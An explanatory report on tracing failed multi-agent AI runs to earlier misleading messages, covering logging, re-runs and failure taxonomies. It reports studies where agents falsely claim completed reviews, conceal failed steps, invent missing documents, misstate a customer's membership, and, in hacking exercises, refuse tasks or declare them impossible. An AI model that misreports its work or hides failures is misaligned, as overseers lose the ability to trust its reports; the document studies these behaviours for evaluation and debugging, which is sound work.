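# Tracing failures in multi-turn agent tasks back to earlier misleading messages

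## What a final score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions as well as giving answers. It can look things up, run code, edit records and send messages to the other participants. Some agents work with one person, as a customer-service assistant does. Others work in teams, where one agent plans, another reads documents and another writes the answer, and each learns about the others' work mostly through text. An obvious mistake near the end of a task can be caused by a misleading sentence several messages earlier. Tracing the failure means working back from the bad result to that sentence and showing that the failure would not have happened without it.

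A task for an agent has an instruction, a set of tools, an environment that the agent can change (such as a booking database or a code repository) and a test of success. A run is one complete attempt at the task, by one agent or a team. A trace is the ordered record of a run. It includes the messages, the tool calls, their results and, if the system logs it, what each agent could see. A step is one action or message by one participant. In conversations with a user, a step is usually called a "turn".

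### How benchmarks score a run

Benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare systems, mostly give a run a final-outcome score, which depends only on the end state or the final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, scores runs this way. In it, one model plays the customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent under test serves that customer. A reference sequence of tool calls produces a target state, and a run succeeds if it ends in an equivalent one. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making agent benchmarks broader and harder, notes that this yes-or-no check overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction, but uses it anyway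 because it is simple and people usually report τ-bench results that way.

There are good reasons to score this way. A program can do it, and Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of grading by program. People who disagree about how an agent should work can still agree on whether the reservation exists. Anthropic also warns against checking instead that the agent took specific steps in a set order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of.

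Checking the end state also catches errors that don't show in the conversation. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of customer-management tasks, describes a purchase in which the agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed inspection. The agent had checked out twice, and the only sign was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. For four systems that the paper examines closely, grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

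The final-outcome score is worth keeping, but there is little anyone can do with it after a failure, as a small example shows.

### A contract and its missing tax

Suppose a firm asks a team of agents what a contract will cost over one year, tax included. At turn 1, a planner asks for the price. At turn 2, a researcher opens the contract and reads "$4,000 a month, excluding 20% tax". At turn 3, the researcher tells the analyst, "The contract costs $4,000 a month". At turn 4, the analyst multiplies by twelve and gets $48,000. At turn 5, a checker, which can open the contract, checks only the multiplication and approves the answer. At turn 6, the writer reports $48,000 to the firm.

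The correct figure is 12 × $4,000 × 1.20 = $57,600, so the run rightly scores 0, but the score shows only that the answer was wrong. The first wrong number in the trace appears at turn 4, where the analyst did correct arithmetic on the information it had. A better calculator would not have helped, because the message at turn 3 had already left out the tax, even though it was literally true.

The checker's behaviour has a close counterpart in recorded runs. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Agents occasionally repeated a peer's computation, but no trace shows an agent going back to the source to test a peer's factual claim. Those agents kept their documents in separate, closed-off environments, so the finding may not fully apply to a team inside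 one firm, where an agent can open the contract with a single call.

The example also illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A misleading message leaves its reader with a false belief that matters to the task, whether or not anyone intended it. The message may be false, incomplete, out of date or ambiguous. Turn 3 misleads because it omits the tax. "Communicative error" is a broader term that also covers misreading a sound message. If turn 3 had mentioned the tax and the analyst had overlooked it, that would still have been a communicative error, even though the message was not misleading.

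Propagation occurs when later steps rely on false or missing information from an earlier step. Here, the tax missing at turn 3 was also left out of the sum at turn 4 and the report at turn 6. Recovery occurs when a participant notices an earlier error and undoes its effect, which could have happened at turn 5. No tool returned an error and no participant objected, so this was a silent failure, meaning a failed run in which no step gives an immediate sign of a problem.

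Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they usually choose the earliest, though they disagree about which rule for assigning blame is right. They can test a suspected error with a counterfactual re-run, which restarts the task from a chosen step with one message changed (here, turn 3 with "plus 20% tax" added) to see whether the outcome changes.

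Researchers grade attribution methods against traces on which people have labelled the responsible step. Step accuracy is how often a method identifies the labelled step, and agent accuracy is how often it identifies the labelled agent. If the label is turn 3 and the same agent wrote turn 2, a method that picks turn 2 has the right agent but the wrong step.

### One score, many causes

A developer who sees only scores of zero cannot tell what kind of failure to repair, because all failures look like a lack of skill in a pass rate. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined transcripts of 6,390 attempts at 71 computer hacking exercises by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30% of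 their messages declaring in some form that the task was impossible as given.

Two systems with the same final score can also fail in different places. Banerjee and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B both succeeded on 64.32% of tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench. GPT-4.1 Nano succeeded on 81% of retail tasks but only 32% of customer support tasks, while Nemotron's failures were spread more evenly across domains. A breakdown by domain helps narrow down what to fix, but it doesn't identify the cause. A team that failed every contract question because it lacked the tax would have the same row in the table as a team that failed them all because it multiplied incorrectly.

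### Successes that conceal violations

A run that scores 1 also needs checking. If the firm in the example had been exempt from the tax, $48,000 would have been correct, and the same six turns would have passed even though the researcher left out the condition and the checker didn't open the contract.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, set out to count successes of this doubtful kind. They call a run a corrupt success when it reaches the correct end state through a violation of procedure. They took the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and ran three models on each task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then acted as judge. It read the full transcript beside the company's policy and the task's reference information, and it marked each run on six points:

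- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were correct
- whether its claims about its own actions matched the tool calls
- whether it reported accurately what the tools had returned
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions, or explained why not

Each mark, like the benchmark's own verdict, is 0 or 1. The stricter score is the product of all seven, so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

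| Model | Retail, reported | Retail, stricter | Airline, reported | Airline, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and domain, involved at least one procedural violation. Counting these violations left the models' ranking unchanged in the airline tasks and made one change in retail, where Mistral fell from ahead of Kimi to behind it. Reliability across repeated attempts fell more than the average scores. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks by the benchmark's count, but at 24% when procedural violations counted as failures.

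In one of the airline runs, the agent sent a misleading message and still got a perfect score. A customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but later passed her to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The run scored 1.0 because the grader required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. The colleague would have had good reason to grant compensation that the customer was not entitled to. That harm would have come after the run ended, so the final state could not have reflected it.

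The reliability of the 27–78% figure depends first on the judge. Human readers checked all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes, and confirmed about 94 or 95% of them for each model. This is good evidence that the judge rarely flagged violations that hadn't happened, but the check didn't cover violations it missed. The judge, GPT-5, also graded its own runs along with those of other models, so it may have been lenient towards itself. The benchmark was also at fault in a few cases. In one, the simulated customer confirmed a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking, and the run passed only because the booking was never made.

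A later study gets a similar result without a judge. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses 47 simulated cases, built from real ones, in which an advocate helps a patient obtain care. As the agent takes each action, a program checks whether the agent has the permission it needs, whether it has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the case forbids the action. Of 1,974 runs by 14 models, 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke a rule on the way. Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, and did so without breaking a rule in 52.5% of its runs. Some models also changed rank when only successes without a broken rule counted, but the benchmark is small and the gaps among the best six are within the margin of error, so the changes near the top mean little.

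These percentages depend heavily on the list of rules. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) found some other deviation in 162 of 175 runs whose final numbers were correct, and adds that the seriousness of a deviation varies by domain. Some violations are trivial. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) analyse a run that scored 1.0 for cancelling a traveller's two duplicate bookings. Their tool marked it down partly because the agent had remarked that the itinerary now made more sense. It also flagged that the agent never checked that the cancellations had gone through, which matters more because a tool call can fail without notice.

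Not every violation is a misleading message. An agent that acts without permission commits a violation even if everything it wrote was accurate. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined by hand, false statements about policy or data, the violations closest to this report's subject, made up about 35% of the violations for GPT-5, 55% for Mistral and 65% for Kimi. These figures combine two of the paper's categories.

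### What tracing adds, and what it costs

Turn-level tracing shows a developer where to intervene. In the contract example, the developer could make the researcher pass on the conditions attached to a price or make the checker open the contract, but the analyst's arithmetic needs no work. Tracing also shortens the list of things to fix, because one early error can cause many later checks to fail. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, following the dependencies between failed checks reduced an average of 6.34 failures per run to 2.65 root causes.

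Reading traces can also show that the agent was not at fault. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the test was fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. A final score is reliable only if the grader is right, and checking that requires reading the runs.

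Looking beyond the final score mostly takes labour. Many of the AI Security Institute's 6,390 transcripts were as long as a novel, and Anthropic describes manual review as slow, uneven in coverage and prone to reviewer fatigue. Model judges are faster, but people need to check their findings. In the corrupt-success study, reviewers confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 findings from the GPT-5 judge. Rules that a program can check avoid that problem, but somebody has to write them. BABA-Bench needed expert advocates to review every case, and its grade still leaves out 134 conduct rules that call for judgement. Automatically identifying the responsible step is even harder than detecting a broken rule, and each counterfactual re-run uses as much compute as the part of the task it repeats.

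Anthropic's warning about rigid tests also applies to tracing if investigators require every run to follow one approved path. Claude Opus 4.5 was once scored as failing a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. But an investigator can find out why a run failed without an approved path. In the contract case, the investigator only needs to ask what the analyst believed about the price at turn 4 and which message led to that belief.

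## Recording a run so that its messages can be traced

An investigator needs more than a list of messages to find out what the analyst believed at turn 4 and which message led to that belief. The developer has to plan to record this information before the run starts. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies and concluded that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that a system failed to log. They also found that logs usually cover each agent's own activity well but cover the links between agents less consistently. Tracing a misleading message depends on those links.

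### What to log for each message

The record should show who sent the message, who received it, when, and what it said in full. It should also show what the sender had seen when it wrote, what the reader saw, and which later steps used the message. For turn 3 of the contract example, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry for turn 3 |
|---|---|
| Message ID | m3 |
| Sender | researcher |
| Reader | analyst |
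| Time sent / received | 10:04:12 / 10:04:13 |
| Full content | "The contract costs $4,000 a month" |
| What the sender had seen | the firm's question ("tax included"); the planner's request (turn 1); the contract (turn 2), which reads "$4,000 a month, excluding 20% tax" |
| What the reader saw | the firm's question and m3 in full, but not the contract |
| Later steps that used it | turn 4 directly (inferred, because the sum starts from $4,000); turns 5 and 6 through turn 4 |

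A record of what the sender could see when it wrote a message helps an investigator tell whether it left out a fact or didn't know it. Here the researcher could see the tax but left it out. What the reader saw needs a separate entry because the system may deliver a message late, shorten it or lose it.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that writes one record when an agent sends a message and another when the recipient gets it. Both records include the sender, the recipient and a message ID, so a program can pair them. They store the content only as a short preview and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text. Matching hashes show that the recipient got exactly what the sender sent. But nobody can rebuild a message from its hash, and the preview may stop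 before the words that matter, so anyone looking for omissions also needs the full text.

A message may be delivered to an agent but still be missing from its prompt, the text the model receives when the system asks for its next output. Saving the complete prompt for every model call is the safest approach.

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in, because a saved prompt proves that the analyst had the message but not that the analyst relied on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph with several types of link, and distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it. For example, turn 3 influenced the $48,000, but the contract does not support $48,000 as a price with tax. Some systems record such links as each step runs. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs them from an ordinary chronological log, though there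 is not yet a benchmark with known correct links to test the results. The record should label a reconstructed link as a hypothesis, like the entry for turn 4 above.

### Why outputs alone are not enough

Many logs keep only what each agent wrote. In the contract example, such a log would contain a request for a price, the statement that the contract costs $4,000 a month, a correct multiplication, an approval and a report. Without the contract text from turn 2, nobody can tell whether turn 3 left out the tax, the contract never mentioned it, or the tool that opened the contract returned only part of the page, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

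Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the missing information matters. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains the 220 runs that failed out of 380 they collected from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task. Magentic-One has a fixed team under an orchestrator, an agent that plans and assigns the work. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software.

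A small program placed between each system and its language model recorded the inputs. It saved every request, passed it to the model, then saved the reply and returned it to the system. The agents' code and prompts stayed the same. The saved requests contain what the agent received at each step, including its instructions and other agents' messages. Each trace also includes metadata on the task, the list of agents, their prompts and tools, and the design of the system. Three people with experience of building such systems read the full traces and labelled the agent and step responsible for the failure.

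Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record and tested how often a model, GPT-4o by default, still found the labelled step. The model either read the whole trace at once or worked as an agent, looking up individual steps as it needed them. Either way, it also had the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

| Record available to the model | Step accuracy, whole trace at once | Step accuracy, looking up steps |
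|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The full record added 12 or 13 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a 76% improvement, is that gain relative to the starting point of 0.17. Agent accuracy rose proportionally less, from 0.51 to 0.62 with the first method and from 0.54 to 0.66 with the second. This makes sense, since an investigator can often guess from the agents' roles which one went wrong without knowing when.

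Inputs helped more than metadata, but metadata is also useful. In the contract example, the list of tools would show that the checker could have opened the contract. That would be relevant under TraceElephant's labelling rule, by which a checker can be at fault for missing an error it was supposed to catch.

Better logs are not sufficient, because GPT-4o still missed the labelled step in about seven in ten runs. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one could gain either more or less from the same inputs.

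The logs in Who&When, an earlier benchmark of 184 failed team runs, contain only outputs. Chen and colleagues judge that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures, or about 39 runs, from these logs. In one case, they re-ran the original system to restore the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. The 21% deserves some caution because they were arguing for their own benchmark, TraceElephant, but the ablation supports the general point. When they removed inputs and metadata from TraceElephant, step accuracy fell to about the level the same model had reached on Who&When (12.5 to 13.5%).

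### Cutting the run into steps

Recording a run also requires deciding what counts as one step. Who&When and TraceElephant both include runs of Magentic-One, but Who&When splits the choice of the next speaker into several steps. Its Magentic-One traces can therefore reach almost 80 steps, although an average run makes only about 29 calls to a model. A finer division gives an attribution method more wrong steps to choose from, so step accuracies from the two benchmarks are hard to compare.

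For tracing messages, it is better to record every message and every tool call as a separate step. If turns 2 and 3 formed a single "researcher" step, a method could identify the right step without showing whether the researcher misread the contract or read it correctly and left out the tax. Developers can group small steps later. The records in llmmas-otel make this easy because they are nested. A run contains phases, a phase contains agents' steps, and those steps contain the messages and calls.

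Numbering the turns is enough when exactly one component acts at a time, as TraceElephant assumes. When agents work in parallel, the log should record both the clock time and which messages each agent had received before it wrote. Suppose the researcher had sent a correction, "plus 20% tax", a second after turn 3, while the analyst was already at work. A log sorted by sending time could place the correction before turn 4, and the analyst would appear to have ignored it. The analyst's saved prompt would show whether the correction had arrived in time.

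The record of a run can become very large. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face incident by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Because there were so many, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

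### Summaries and private reasoning

Long runs can exceed what a model can read at once, so some systems replace older messages with a summary. A summary can mislead like any other message. Suppose turn 3 had mentioned the tax, but an automatic summary had shortened it to "$4,000 a month" before the analyst read it. Someone who saw only the original messages in the log would think the analyst had overlooked the tax. The log should keep the summary, the messages it replaced and the prompts in which it appeared.

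Many agents also write out reasoning that the other agents never receive. The trace should include this reasoning but keep it separate from the messages, because the analyst cannot have been misled by something it never saw. The researcher's reasoning might show that it expected somebody else to add the tax, or that it overlooked the condition. Turn 3 misled the analyst in either case, but the developer would fix each problem differently.

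The log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues found that fewer systems record reasoning than record inputs and outputs. Some tools try to reconstruct missing reasoning from what an agent read and wrote, but the result is only a plausible account. If a developer can add only reasoning or inputs to the logs, inputs are the better choice. Who&When's logs already include some reasoning, and Chen and colleagues argue that the main thing missing from the logs is the context in which each agent made its decisions.

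### Saving states for a later re-run

A counterfactual re-run has to start from the middle of a run. Restarting from turn 1 is a poor substitute because model outputs vary between runs, and the researcher might happen to mention the tax the second time. The system therefore has to save its state during the run: each agent's memory, its position in the environment (such as the web page it has open), and the model and settings it uses.

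Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a tool for this called AGDebugger. They first interviewed five developers of agent teams at Microsoft, who complained that testing any change meant restarting the whole run and waiting to see whether the error came back. AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before the system processes each new message. In the contract example, a developer would use it as follows:

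1. The developer opens turn 3 in the message history and adds "plus 20% tax".
2. AGDebugger restores every agent to the state it was in just before the system processed turn 3.
3. It puts the edited message back in the queue, and the analyst receives it in place of the original.
4. The agents carry on from there in a new branch, while the original run stays available for comparison.

AGDebugger restores an agent's earlier state only approximately. The agent's developer must write the functions that save and load its state, and must decide how much detail to keep. An agent that browses the web returns to the same address and position on the page, but the website may have changed. AGDebugger also cannot reverse actions in the outside world, such as sending an email.

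Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with 14 people at the same company. Six of them looked for errors in two failed runs, using the full tool for one and a version without resets for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full tool. They also spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything, so being able to reset a run did not spare them the work of finding a suspect message.

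The other eight received a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. They edited 24 messages in total, and 14 of those edits made an instruction more specific. Only two people reached the right answer, both by editing a message near the beginning. Several were unsure whether their edits had any effect, partly because the agents' behaviour varies between runs even without edits. The study was small and used only two tasks. It gives stronger evidence that developers want to edit messages and re-run than that this helps them find the cause quickly.

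### Storage and privacy

Saving every prompt stores the same text many times. If each of 29 calls to a model adds one message, and every prompt repeats all the earlier ones, the log will hold 29 × 28 ÷ 2 = 406 copies of earlier messages. A developer can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once and listing, for each prompt, the IDs of the messages it contained. The system must then also save anything it added, cut or summarised when building the prompt.

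*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests another way to save space, by keeping full records of high-risk actions and only summaries of low-risk ones. This is risky for tracing messages. Turn 3 was a routine remark about a price, and a system that summarised such remarks might well have discarded the evidence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traceability into text generation, so that investigators can recover more directly which agent contributed what. This could identify the researcher as the source of turn 3, but investigators would still need the contract text from turn 2 to show that the researcher had left something out.

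Full traces also expose more private information than final answers do. One study in Wang and colleagues' log-analysis survey found that agents can pass one another sensitive details that never appear in the output. Chen and colleagues limited the risk by using public benchmark tasks and a browser with no personal history. They also filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers, then checked each released trace by hand.

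A firm that works with real contracts cannot rely on public tasks, and redaction can destroy the evidence it needs. If the firm replaced the contract text at turn 2 with a hash, an investigator could not see the omission at turn 3, just as with a log that records only outputs. The firm could instead keep the full trace for a limited time, let only the people investigating failures read it, and give everyone else a redacted copy.

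## Deciding which messages are misleading

With a full record of the run, an investigator can ask three questions about any message:

1. What did the sender know when it wrote the message?
2. What did the reader need to know for its next step?
3. What would a reasonable reader conclude, given everything else it could see?

A message is misleading if it would give a reasonable reader a false belief about something the reader needed to know. What the sender knew doesn't affect whether the message is misleading, but it helps the investigator find where the false belief began. The sender can be an agent, a tool or a user. For example, a user may give wrong advice about how to fix a fault.

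At turn 3 of the contract example, the researcher knew that the price excluded tax and that the firm wanted tax included. The analyst needed either a price that included tax or the rate to add. Because the analyst couldn't see the contract, a reasonable reader in its position would take "The contract costs $4,000 a month" as an answer to the firm's question and conclude that the $4,000 included tax. That conclusion is false and changes the final figure, so turn 3 is misleading. An investigator may decide that the analyst should have asked about the tax, which would make turn 4 an error too, but turn 3 would still be misleading.

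Small changes to the facts would change the verdict. If the firm had asked for the price before tax, the omission would not have mattered. If the contract tool had cut the sentence off after "$4,000 a month", turn 3 would still have misled the analyst, but the researcher would only have passed on a misleading tool result.

People can disagree about what a reasonable reader would conclude from a message. Annotators usually know more than the reader did, so an omission can look harmless to an annotator who has just read the contract. Annotators should judge the message using only the reader's saved prompt.

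### Seven kinds of misleading message

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement | The researcher writes "$4,000 a month, tax included". |
| Omitted condition | The researcher writes "$4,000 a month" and leaves out the tax, as at turn 3. |
| Stale information | The researcher quotes last year's price after the firm has signed a new contract. |
| Guess stated as fact | The researcher can't open the contract and writes "$4,000 a month" because similar contracts cost that much. |
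| False report of completion | The checker writes "checked against the contract" but never opened it. |
| Ignored correction | The analyst receives the correction "plus 20% tax" and still sends the writer $48,000. |
| Withheld disagreement | The checker suspects that the tax is missing but approves the answer because the others agree. |

One message can belong to several kinds. Ambiguous messages also count if the reader is likely to choose the wrong meaning.

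A guessed figure can mislead even if it turns out to be right, because the reader believes that somebody looked it up. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of what agents report after a tool fails, similarly defines false success as an unsupported claim that an unavailable action or task succeeded.

### Misleading without intent

The definition of a misleading message leaves out intent because a language model's intent is hard to establish, and the reader forms the same false belief whether or not the model meant to mislead.

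Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that researchers can measure misleading reports without determining intent. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of documents or code and to say how they had scoped the review. A program then checked which files' contents had reached the agent, counting a file if the agent had received even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient test, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

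A model judge compared the reports from those incomplete runs with the list of files the agent had missed. In 52.8% of the reports the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4% after rounding.

Counting omissions greatly changes how the models compare. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and never simply left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 9.8% and left the gap unmentioned in 65.9% of its incomplete runs. A judge that looked only for false statements would have ranked Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the 12 by a wide margin. The false claims also hid real problems. Agents that made them missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

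A message can mislead even when the run succeeds, as the "Gold member" summary did in the airline task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents' reports.

### Agents that conceal a failed step

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied false reports of completion by making tasks impossible and checking whether the agent said so. They borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their managers. Their 200 tasks used ordinary requests, with no pressure to lie, and blocked the agent in five ways:

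- **Broken reader:** every tool for reading the attached file failed.
- **Irrelevant file:** the file opened but did not contain what the agent needed.
- **Decoy:** the requested file would not open, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder.
- **No download tool:** the agent had to download a document and then do a second task, but had no way to download it.
- **No such document:** the document the agent had to download did not exist.

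GPT-5 judged the final responses. The table shows how often, in percent, each model failed to report the problem. For the decoy tasks, it shows how often the model used the decoy's content without reporting that it couldn't open the requested file. The last column shows how often the model invented the nonexistent document and saved it as if it were real.

| Model | Broken reader | Irrelevant file | Decoy | No download tool | No such document | Document invented |
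|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 35.0 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 80.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus | 72.5 | 80.0 | 55.0 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.0 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50.0 | 72.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 70.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 47.5 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
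| Kimi-K2 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 67.5 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| Average | 62.5 | 76.4 | 53.6 | 72.1 | 60.7 | 45.0 |

GPT-5 has zeros in the last two columns even though it often wrote a substitute file, because it said that the file was synthetic, and Guo and colleagues counted any such hint as honest. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results from Smyth and colleagues are better evidence that misleading reports remain common, though they come from a different kind of task.

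The word "deception" is stronger than the study's formal definition, which is

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full trace. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report looks like a success and the trace shows a failure. Read literally, this covers honest mistakes such as the contract run, where the writer reports $48,000 without knowing that the tax is missing.

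Some of the traces show more than an honest mistake. In one, the agent gave a specific dose for a drug after its log contained the entry "Dose found: None". The agent therefore had evidence that it lacked the answer, but this doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

The instructions also contributed to the concealment. Many of the broken-reader and irrelevant-file tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which made it hard to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models, the concealment rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An answer of just "B" misleads the user whatever the reason for it, but a developer can prevent some of these cases by allowing "I could not open the file" as an answer.

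In slides for a 2026 conference, Guo and colleagues report another test in which the agent had a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Concealment fell from 92.5% to 25% on the broken-reader tasks, but only from 52.5% to 45% on the decoy tasks. The drop may be smaller on the decoy tasks because an agent with a plausible substitute doesn't treat the task as failed.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes that when a tool fails, an invented value and a truthful failure report get the same score if both count as wrong answers. A final-outcome score therefore gives developers no reason to prefer the truthful report.

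### Two taxonomies of team failures

Researchers have also built longer lists of failures from the traces of agent teams. The best-known early one is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators studied five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the taxonomy later covered 1,642 traces from seven systems. MAST's three groups of failures are flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification.

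MAST fits the contract run well. Turn 3 is an example of "information withholding", which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as failing to share critical data across agents, and turn 5 is an example of "incorrect verification". MAST also has types for ignoring another agent's input and for failing to ask for clarification, but it has no separate type for a guess stated as fact or a false report of completion.

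*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' runs and put information withholding at 0.8%. This figure doesn't show that omissions are rare in general, because an annotator can recognise one only if the record shows what the sender knew.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, concentrated on debates. In most of their set-ups, each agent first answers a question alone. The agents then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and can revise their own answers over several rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from these 3,211 traces in four steps:

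1. They chose six parent categories in advance.
2. GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, summarised each trace and proposed three to eight short descriptions of what had gone wrong, with evidence for each.
3. The model sorted the descriptions into the parent categories and suggested finer labels, which the researchers edited.
4. Further rounds grouped the descriptions that fitted nowhere, added labels for them where they formed a clear pattern, and split labels that had grown too large.

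The process produced 26 finer labels, three of which divide further. A trace can have several labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Parent category | Share of failed traces | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% | The group doesn't repair an error when it has the chance. |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% | Agents agree without checking the answer. |
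| Coordination and orchestration | 53.0% | A moderator picks the wrong answer. |
| Tool and evidence use | 44.5% | Agents ignore or don't share a tool's result. |
| Reasoning and task understanding | 43.3% | An agent misunderstands the question. |
| Communication and deliberation | 14.2% | Agents don't challenge one another's weak reasoning. |

To test the taxonomy, Pitre and colleagues gave each of 200 random failed traces to three annotators. The annotators first described what had gone wrong without seeing the labels, and 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of the finer labels. This is good evidence that the list covers most of the errors people notice in such debates, though it is weakened by the fact that the researchers themselves matched the descriptions to the labels.

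The annotators then chose labels from the taxonomy. Their agreement, measured by Jaccard score, was 0.82 for the parent categories and 0.73 for the finer labels. The score is the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one chooses "omitted condition" and the other chooses both that and "ignored correction", the score is 1/2. Jaccard scores don't correct for chance agreement, which could be high here because about 95% of failed traces have a recovery failure. Two annotators who always ticked that box would often agree.

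Turn 3 is harder to classify because it fits both "poor information sharing" and "tool/evidence result ignored or not shared", which fall under different parent categories. Pitre and colleagues found the first in only 29 traces and the second in 300. Omissions like turn 3 may be rare in their traces because debaters work on the same question and read one another's explanations, whereas the analyst depended entirely on the researcher for the price. The study also leaves out most teams that work mainly through files and tools. MAST is therefore the better starting point for the contract team, while the newer taxonomy is more useful for debates, where ignored corrections and withheld disagreement matter more.

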